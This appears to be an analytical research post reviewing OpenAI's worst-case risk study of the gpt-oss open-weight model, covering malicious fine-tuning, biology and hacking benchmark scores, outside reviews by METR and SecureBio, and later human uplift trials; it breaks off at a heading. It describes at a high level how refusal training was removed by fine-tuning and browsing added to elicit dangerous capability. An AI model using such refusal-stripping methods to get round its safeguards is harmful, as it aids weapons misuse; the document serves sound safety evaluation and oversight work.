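To limit what gpt-oss learned, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of its original training data, especially on biosecurity, and reduced several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar scores on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better on the biology tests, but the two models scored about the same.

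Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains in safety, but that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The second conclusion is more comforting, but the evidence for it is weaker. Halving a large collection of biology texts may remove very little knowledge, since textbooks and papers repeat one another, so it is quite different from removing every document on a specific dangerous technique. o4-mini's data may also have gone through the same hazard filter as gpt-oss's, in which case the comparison can't show what the filter did.

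The finding is therefore consistent with the research suggesting that thorough filtering resists tampering better than refusal training, and it doesn't show that restoring the hazardous documents would be harmless.

### Does "minimal marginal risk" fit the numbers?

After presenting the internal biology scores, Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss "represents a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". The fairest check is to compare the three rival models with the version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests but did not yet have a browser, because this setup is closest to how OpenAI tested the rivals.

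On that basis, gpt-oss trailed the best rival by 7.6 points on Tacit Knowledge, 14.3 on Gryphon Free Response and 1.3 on ProtocolQA. An attacker who already had all three Chinese models would have gained nothing from gpt-oss on these tests. After full malicious fine-tuning, it moved ahead by 1.1 points on Tacit Knowledge and 4.4 on ProtocolQA, but with a browser and special training that the rivals lacked. It remained 5.3 points behind Qwen 3 on Gryphon Free Response. The results so far are consistent with the word "minimal".

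On TroubleshootingBench, by contrast, the altered gpt-oss beat the best rival by 7.3 points, a lead that Wallace and colleagues report was statistically significant. Unequal treatment of the models can't fully explain the lead, because the released model, which had no browser or malicious training, was also significantly ahead, by 4.6 points.

The altered model answered about 13 of the 52 questions correctly, and the best rival fewer than 10. If each model had answered every question once, chance could easily have produced a gap of that size, since the typical error in the difference would be about 8 percentage points. OpenAI presumably detected such a small lead by asking each question many times, which averages out the luck of individual attempts. Repetition does not remove the luck of which questions the scientists happened to write, so even if the lead on these 52 questions is real, it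 may shrink on another 52.

Even so, gpt-oss's lead in troubleshooting complicates OpenAI's argument that the model was below High. Open models were weakest at troubleshooting, and the argument relied on that weakness. If troubleshooting is what stops most novices, an improvement there would help an attacker more than the same improvement on questions that every model already answers well. However, the altered model still got about three-quarters of the troubleshooting questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

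SecureBio's tests also suggest a more than minimal difference, at least compared with DeepSeek R1. With browsing, the altered model led R1 by 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points on the three tests in the table. When neither model had a browser, gpt-oss led by 15.3 points on World-Class Biology. Browsing raised R1's score on that test by about 16 points, so the quality of the search tool could matter more than the difference between the models. OpenAI acknowledged some uncertainty about the browsing set-up it used for R1.

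SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, because they came out after the analysis was complete. OpenAI based its statement that they had caught up with gpt-oss on its own follow-up comparisons. They had mostly caught up on the internal tests, but not on TroubleshootingBench, where both scored slightly below R1. Nobody reported whether they had caught up on World-Class Biology.

Wallace and colleagues write in their introduction that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new capability in biology without significantly advancing the frontier. This more careful wording fits the evidence better than "minimal marginal risk", which draws a conclusion about danger from a difference in test scores.

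### Training on hacking exercises

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, university and ungraded difficulty. It reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and had a web browser.

The model could use its browser to look up published solutions to old challenges. To prevent this, OpenAI used o3 to compile a list of websites with solutions or source code and blocked them, along with pages that contained the hidden answer and most pages that named the challenge. OpenAI saw no cases of the model cheating with its browser. The blocks may have made browsing look less useful than it would be to a real attacker, because sites with solutions often also explain the underlying techniques.

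OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out a complete attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for any of the cyber tests, but they expected a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

### Twelve attempts at every challenge

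OpenAI scored the challenges with pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can often keep trying and needs to get in only once.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a challenge at least once in twelve attempts (pass@12) is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. A model that always solves one challenge in ten and never solves the other nine also succeeds on 10% of single attempts, but its pass@12 is still 10% because more attempts don't help it with those nine. Real models fall between these two cases.

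On the professional challenges, the model with hacking training did slightly better than the released gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports in the model card that the hacking-trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues call the paper's margins of error 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover 90%. They also reflect only the variation between attempts at the same challenges, not how the models might do on different ones.

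No model completed any of the cyber ranges unaided. OpenAI's documents differ on whether any succeeded when given hints in the form of a rough attack plan. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored 0% unless it had hints, which implies that some then succeeded, but according to the model card, none did even with hints. Both documents show that in August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could carry out by itself an attack that OpenAI considered easy for a professional.

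### Why hacking practice helped so little

Removing refusals and allowing browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The released gpt-oss had not refused any of the cyber tasks to begin with. Even after OpenAI trained the model to solve challenges with a browser, it didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something that helped it progress only 4% of the time.

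Most failures also came from weaknesses that would affect any long computer task and had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, gave up too early on promising approaches and sometimes guessed the answer. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long computer tasks, 264 more exercises were unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

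OpenAI tried other methods, including training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None improved the score by more than four points or brought it to o3's level.

This explanation supports OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss, since it gives a reason for the small gains other than a lack of effort. But if poor general ability held gpt-oss back, any developer who improved that ability would produce a model that was better at hacking without training it on hacking at all. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, citing their growing ability to work by themselves for long periods, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the best open models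 only four or five months behind closed ones on short cyber tasks.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker who can't improve the model can still run it more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a pass rate of 75% on the professional set. They got this figure by fitting a curve to the scores they had:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

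Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α (alpha) describes how much each further attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula gives the 72% in the example above. If α is below 1, later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures. With p at 10% and α at 0.5, twelve attempts are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, so pass@12 is 31% instead of 72%.

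The estimate is very sensitive to α. If p is 10%, reaching 75% takes 14 attempts when α is 1, about 170 when it is 0.5 and about 630 when it is 0.4. These values of p and α are invented, because Wallace and colleagues did not publish theirs. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times for the scores in its model card. If the curve used a similar number of runs, the estimate extrapolates to more than 20 times as many. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, and their figure of 367 attempts is best read as "probably hundreds".

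OpenAI also does not make clear what pass rate would have worried it. The text gives 75% as the target, but the chart caption describes 50% as professional human level and gives hundreds of attempts for that rate too. Under the fitted formula, reaching 50% would take at most half as many attempts as reaching 75%, so no more than about 184.

Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts to find weaknesses in open-source code, because nobody sees the failures. But hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably attract attention.

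### Reasons OpenAI gave for doubting its estimate

Wallace and colleagues call their study imperfect in many ways, and several of the limitations they describe suggest that real attackers could do better than they did. Their hacking exercises covered cryptography well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also ran the model with basic supporting software, although other researchers had already got better results by helping a model track its progress and dividing the work among several copies.

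These gaps weaken the claim that gpt-oss was below the High threshold more than they weaken the claim that it added little to existing open models. Better software would also help an attacker using DeepSeek R1 or Qwen 3, so the difference between the models might stay about the same. But the High threshold is fixed, so better methods could bring gpt-oss closer to it.

The choice of tests could have shifted the results in either direction. The ranking of gpt-oss against rival models and human experts changes from one test to the next, as the biology scores show. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that gpt-oss might have unintended effects in areas they did not measure.

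"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" acknowledges that it judges marginal risk only by test scores, although models can differ in other ways that matter to an attacker. Ease of use probably adds to the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The larger version has about 117 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1 and about a trillion for Kimi K2, so it is much cheaper to run and retrain. Someone with one good graphics card would find it more useful than a larger model with the same scores.

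Factual errors, however, make a model less useful, especially to a novice, who is less able than an expert to catch them. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b, without browsing, gave wrong answers to 49% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini. The questions were unrelated to weapons, and OpenAI did not publish the same figures for the rival open models.

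## Who checked OpenAI's assessment

OpenAI's researchers designed the gpt-oss study, ran most of the tests and wrote up the results. A committee of the company's leaders then decided that the model was below High. Before the release, OpenAI invited comments on its method from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how well AI agents exploit software flaws. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged them to "independently review and validate" the method. METR described a narrower role in its own account, published in October 2025.

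### What METR saw

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that would either bring out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add useful tests, that mattered for catastrophic risk, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The time limit made OpenAI more likely to act on the advice, but it ruled out slow experiments. A laboratory trial with novices, which would have measured uplift directly, could hardly have been completed in that time.

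METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. It also met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The preliminary results and transcripts came from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' comments. That was a good time to ask for advice on the method. By its own account, however, METR judged OpenAI's response from the published paper, when anyone could already download the weights.

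METR's review is evidence that specialists improved the tests. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI was right to release it, so the review is not an endorsement of the release.

### The six urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of the company's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test might largely determine whether a model counted as High.

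| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results were robust | Fixed faults that had made scores too high, and retested every model |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published plots of scores against the number of attempts |
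| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described its assumed attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

METR classed the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. It was fairly generous about the fourth, because it had asked about low-resource attackers and the attacker in OpenAI's paper has a seven-figure computing budget, which is low only for a leading AI company. OpenAI put off estimating what an attack would cost.

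The ProtocolQA correction lowered the models' scores, which supported OpenAI's claim that they fell short of experts. The correction was still justified, and the request for it came from outside OpenAI. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online, so the claim no longer depended on a single troubleshooting test.

### Nine recommendations or eight?

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and not the one about safeguards. The ninth is probably the recommendation about the criteria for High, which OpenAI lists as implemented in the model card because it says it clarified them.

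The model card contains a different nine, which is the number of urgent recommendations from all the reviewers that OpenAI acted on. OpenAI reports there that the reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and that it acted on 11 in total. Subtracting METR's figures would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent, which is impossible. The numbers fit if OpenAI merged duplicates and another reviewer rated something urgent that METR had ranked lower.

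What OpenAI turned down matters more than the exact count. It explains three of its 11 rejections, all of them urgent recommendations, though none was among METR's urgent six:

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and keeps the best, to every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from the rest.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap.
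- A reviewer wanted to know how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless substitute questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

The last reply is accurate, but it points to a weakness in the tests. Someone planning an attack might use a closed model for ordinary biology and turn to an open one only when the closed model refused. Tests with harmless questions cannot measure how much the open model would then add. OpenAI could have compared the models on the Gryphon questions about biological attacks, the one exception it acknowledged, because closed models did refuse those.

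OpenAI gave no reasons for the other eight rejections. Those rejections must include most of METR's six ideas for new tests, since OpenAI adopted only two. METR does not describe the other four in its account, so readers cannot judge whether those tests might have changed the result.

### Thresholds that OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI did not resolve METR's request for the criteria that make a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

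Researchers preregister a study by recording, before they see the results, what they will measure and what thresholds would count as a positive finding. This stops them from changing the thresholds afterwards. A private record can still help researchers stick to their thresholds, but outsiders have only the company's word that these were set in advance and left unchanged. OpenAI could have shown METR a dated copy under their existing nondisclosure agreement, so the need to keep the thresholds from the public does not explain why METR did not see them.

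The interpretation of the published scores depends on the missing criteria. On Tacit Knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus, so whether it passed depends on which baseline OpenAI used. In the model card, OpenAI calls the expert score on another test, TroubleshootingBench, an "indicative threshold", but does not explain how many such thresholds a model must cross to be classified as High.

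It is also unclear why OpenAI judged o3 to be below High, since the model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests. OpenAI may require a model to beat the experts on every test to be rated High. That would be a lenient rule for an irreversible release, because one weak result would clear the model. Or OpenAI may have set its thresholds somewhere other than the expert baselines. An earlier post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), questioned how the company placed o1-preview below High.

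Tying the decision to a fixed formula has drawbacks. Tests go out of date, and a new one such as TroubleshootingBench has no established threshold. Judgement can also make a developer more careful, as when OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. METR accepted that new benchmarks make fixed thresholds difficult, but suggested that developers could update the thresholds regularly if they showed the new ones to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that used them.

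METR also disclosed that OpenAI had requested one material edit. METR's discussion of the criteria for High had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI considers the contents of such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did. METR states that its conclusions did not change. But the edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met, and readers cannot see how the paper's treatment of that recommendation had changed from the draft.

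### SecureBio tested the model

SecureBio and METR both commented on the method, but only SecureBio tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss. An outside organisation therefore produced some of the evidence that gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3.

SecureBio checked the model's abilities, while METR checked how OpenAI had measured them. Neither tested whether someone else could have trained a more dangerous version from the released weights. SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had trained, so it would probably have missed any ability that OpenAI's training left hidden.

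OpenAI reported SecureBio's findings in its own documents. By 2026, SecureBio was publishing such assessments itself. For GPT-5.5, a closed model, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions for a week in April, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. It reported that the model beat every human expert score on its question sets.

METR has had access to much more than a draft and some transcripts when reviewing another company's work. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and it interviewed key employees.

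### What other critics made of it

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave the most detailed independent reading in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025). He was fairly happy with the tests and thought OpenAI had chosen its outside experts reasonably. He accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological attacks, but he did not think the tests ruled out High capability. He estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss would in retrospect deserve that label, and about 35% for o3.

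His estimate for o3 undermines a central step in OpenAI's argument, which relied on o3 being below High. These percentages are one researcher's guesses, but they express a degree of certainty, which a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. OpenAI has never stated how sure it needs to be that a model is below High before it publishes the weights.

Greenblatt also wondered what the outside experts thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation, and recommended asking such experts for their view in future. METR later partly answered this question by reporting that OpenAI had not asked it to judge the release or the soundness of the thresholds.

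He nevertheless tentatively supported the release. He guessed that it might cause about 2,000 deaths through bioterrorism, but expected the model's value for safety research to outweigh them in the long run. A commenter on the post argued that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks and that it was too weak elsewhere to be dangerous. Greenblatt found this plausible and added that many competing open models probably had the same flaw.

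In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz approved of testing a fine-tuned model against both a fixed threshold and existing open models, provided that OpenAI would have cancelled the release if the results had been different. He was less convinced by the results themselves. He thought one biology chart showed "a potentially substantial jump", and he shared Wallace and colleagues' worry that small increases could add up over a series of releases.

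Mowshowitz's main objection was that rival developers would train their own models on gpt-oss's output and learn OpenAI's methods from it, and he called the release a huge mistake for that reason. The study tested biological and hacking ability, so its results don't address this objection.

He also quotes two others who were more positive. David Manheim, who dislikes the open release of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, though he called this "a very low bar". Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities according to his Lawfare biography, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had adopted. But he added that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not done so, and had quietly dropped the commitment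 a few weeks after he pointed this out.

### The case against judging one's own release

Adler's complaint extends beyond one broken promise, because a company that writes its own testing rules can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. The company also chooses the baseline, the threshold, how much effort to put into testing and what to publish, and it gains users, influence and goodwill if it concludes that the model is safe to release. Even honest staff can decide close questions in favor of the result they hope for.

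In 2025, for example, Meta added existing AI models to its baseline. There are good arguments for the newer baseline, but it makes a significant uplift harder to find, and Meta was changing a test that its own models had to pass.

The amount of effort a developer puts in can bias the result in a similar way. More training, better software and more attempts usually raise a model's score, so a developer that keeps trying is more likely to find a reason not to release. In a human trial, recruiting fewer people makes a null result more likely. A careful developer will keep testing anyway, but it has to spend money on work that, if successful, leads it to cancel its own product.

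Choosing which trials to publish can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model improves people's scores by half a standard deviation, and a developer runs three separate trials with 20 people in each group. Each trial has about a 65% chance of finding no significant effect, so there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.35³) that at least one will find none. A developer that could pick which trial to publish would nearly always have a null result available. Nothing suggests that Meta or OpenAI did this, but someone reading a single study cannot rule it out unless the developer announced its trials in advance.

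Two months before the gpt-oss release, Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, addressed the broader question of who should decide whether to release models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He argued that a company would be taking a "unilateral and aggressive action" if it published the weights of a model with a reasonable chance of being that capable, unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also wanted experts without a conflict of interest to examine the company's tests and be free to comment publicly.

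He estimated that open models above that level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mainly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he put at 30 million deaths. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of such a pandemic would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, and he thought the true rise would be somewhat larger. No uplift trial could measure so small a change in the risk of such a rare event, so someone has to estimate it and decide what benefits would justify it. He also reasoned that the people who might die have no say in a company's internal committee.

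Greenblatt thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the deaths, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of losing control of much more powerful AI. People less worried about that risk could accept all his other numbers and reach the opposite conclusion. That is a good reason to separate the measurement, which specialists can do, from the decision to release, which trades off different people's interests.

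### Why developers still do the testing

Only the developer has the weights before a release, so outsiders who wait to download them can't affect the decision to release. Developers also know their models best. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which the company would be reluctant to share. A less skilled team might have elicited less of the model's capability and reported a falsely reassuring result.

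Cost need not have prevented outside testing. Few non-profits could spend millions of dollars on fine-tuning, but most of the gain for gpt-oss in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. An outside team with early access could have tested that cheaper version, and could have fine-tuned the rival models that OpenAI did not.

Developers are also right to keep some details secret. Publishing the attack questions or the altered weights would help the people the study is meant to guard against, and Wallace and colleagues described their procedure only in outline for this reason. But a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement can see more than the public. The risk of misuse also doesn't justify withholding the number of people in a trial or the score at which a model would have been rated High.

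The best defence of OpenAI is that most developers publish nothing comparable. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of malicious fine-tuning before release. If critics concentrate on the company that published its methods and the recommendations it rejected, other developers may conclude that publishing nothing is safer. OpenAI acted more responsibly than developers that did less, and it deserves credit for its disclosure, but the comparison doesn't show how capable gpt-oss is, so critics can still doubt OpenAI's conclusion.

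The same paper warns that, without standard procedures, developers may miss dangerous abilities or be tempted to game the tests with superficial safeguards. Governments could set such procedures, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), a voluntary American scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not cover open ones. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, provide some independent scrutiny because the assessors publish their own findings. However, each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

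## Larger trials and what they imply for the earlier null results

Neither Meta nor OpenAI tested anyone in a laboratory, and Meta's volunteers had only hours with Llama 3. Trials published from late 2025 onwards gave people more time, involved more people or used newer models. Participants gained a lot on written biology questions and much less, if anything, in laboratory work. Most of the models were closed, so these results can't establish how dangerous any particular open release was. They are more useful for judging whether trials like Meta's would have detected uplift if it existed.

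### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempt tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, compared with six hours in Meta's planning trial.

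Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Participants received no protocol or technical help and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people managed this with the internet alone and four with the models.

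| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

(Some of these percentages were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.) The tests were one-sided, designed to detect only a benefit from the models, which makes a benefit easier to detect.

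Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, and calculated that about 150 people would give it a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate to 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to 17.4%. Reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself would have taken roughly 250 people in each group.

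A power analysis depends on a guess about a trial's results. Active Site consulted experts and ran a pilot but still guessed badly, which weakens Meta's assurance that a "robust power analysis" had shown its planning trial to be large enough. Meta scored every plan, so its trial didn't depend on a handful of people finishing, but Meta could still have misjudged how widely the scores would vary.

### Progress short of completion

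If Active Site had published only its main outcome, the trial would have looked like another null result. The secondary results are more favourable to the models. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with access to models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The p-value overstates the strength of this evidence, because people who kept attending may differ from those who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

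People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the completion rate was higher with models than without on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model's assumptions) from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access may therefore have slightly reduced success or substantially increased it, but a very large increase is unlikely. A developer reporting "no significant uplift" could give the same kind of range.

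An earlier laboratory pilot pointed the same way but was far too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the difference.

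### Large gains on written questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

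Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as many correct answers. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is actually a ratio of odds (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% with models and 10.4% without on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Novices with models scored above the expert averages of 22.2% and 31.0%, but they could take an hour and a half per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes.

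These figures come from fewer people than it appears. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did the coding and longer design tasks, usually one each. Using many questions makes the estimate for those ten people more precise, but it reveals less about how other novices would do. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which could have made them better than average at using them.

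Models gave no advantage on only one set of tasks, a long virology problem. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with them scored 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the method, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the problem tested how well people could interpret a paper they already had, when much of a model's value lies in finding the information. The researchers had also left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. If their explanation is right, the choice of baseline matters a great deal, because a model could look very useful compared with a search engine but nearly useless to people who already have the right paper.

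### Why people gained more on paper than at the bench

The two trials' results differ by more than chance would easily explain, although the trials measured different things. On the scale that Active Site used, Zhang and colleagues' interval is about 2.4 to 5.3 times as many successes, which barely overlaps with Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

A novice can answer a written question correctly by copying a model's answer without understanding it. In the laboratory, a novice with correct instructions still has to carry them out, notice when something looks wrong and keep the cells free of contamination. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

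Active Site's main outcome also suffered from a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that almost everyone fails with or without help. Requiring several successes in a row makes this worse. If half of all participants pass each of three independent stages, 12.5% will pass all three. If a model raises the pass rate at one stage from 50% to 60%, overall completion rises only to 15%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points rather than ten. Meta's hacking trial had the same problem in its last phase.

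People in both trials also seem to have got less from the models than they could have. On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with access to models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some novices relied on the models too little. But the novices did better than any model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

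At Active Site, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may be why the model group did no better at assembling DNA.

These findings matter for interpreting OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, because Zhang and colleagues' trial included the four SecureBio tests OpenAI used among its eight sets of tasks. A model's own score can be a poor predictor of what a novice achieves with it, even on the same written test. The laboratory results show a second gap between answering questions and doing the work. Both gaps suggest OpenAI's benchmarks overstated what an ordinary novice could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. However, Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not a worst-case estimate, since users will improve and developers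 will build better tools around the models.

### Amazon's trial with 527 people

The trial most like Meta's planning study came from Amazon, which worked with specialists at the firm Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes how 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They used an Amazon model that the company had not yet released and does not name.

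Amazon divided the participants in each field into three groups. One planned for six hours with only the internet. Another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day, then spent four hours on the second day revising the plan with it. This let Amazon test separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

The second comparison has the same flaw as Meta's hacking trial. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come from the extra four hours. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it avoids this problem.

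Sixty-seven experts marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon decided in advance that uplift would be "material" if a score rose by at least a tenth of the scoring scale and the rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These conditions had to hold both for writing plans and for revising them.

Amazon found material uplift for radiological attacks but none for biological or nuclear attacks. For chemical attacks, the model improved some of the non-scientific parts of revised plans, but not by enough to meet the threshold. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, but as in the other trials, good output from a model did not reliably make its users much better.

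The trial was less sensitive than its total of 527 suggests, because Amazon analysed each field separately. For biology, it compared 49 people who started with the model to 90 who did not. The smallest detectable effect was therefore about 0.5 standard deviations before correction for multiple comparisons, and about 0.7 if the correction covered 25 comparisons, a number used here only as an illustration. The biological result is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

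Amazon still gave readers far more to work with than Meta had:

| | Meta's planning trial | Amazon's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number not published | 527 |
| Size of each group | Not published | 35 to 49 people in each field |
| Markers | Fields of expertise | 67 people, with the qualifications required of them |
| What would count as uplift | Not published | A numerical rule set in advance |
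| Results | A statement that uplift was not significant | Differences for each measure and stage |
| Model | Llama 3 405B and 70B | Not named |

Amazon published an unfavourable finding, but its disclosure has gaps too. The published group sizes add up to 531, not 527, and without the model's name nobody can compare the result with the model's later performance.

After finding radiological uplift, Amazon trained the model on examples designed to counter it and updated the system that filters the model's inputs and outputs. In a retest, the model no longer crossed the threshold. Users of an open-weight model could undo both measures, so a developer that found the same uplift in one might have to withhold the weights.

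### Problems that researchers report

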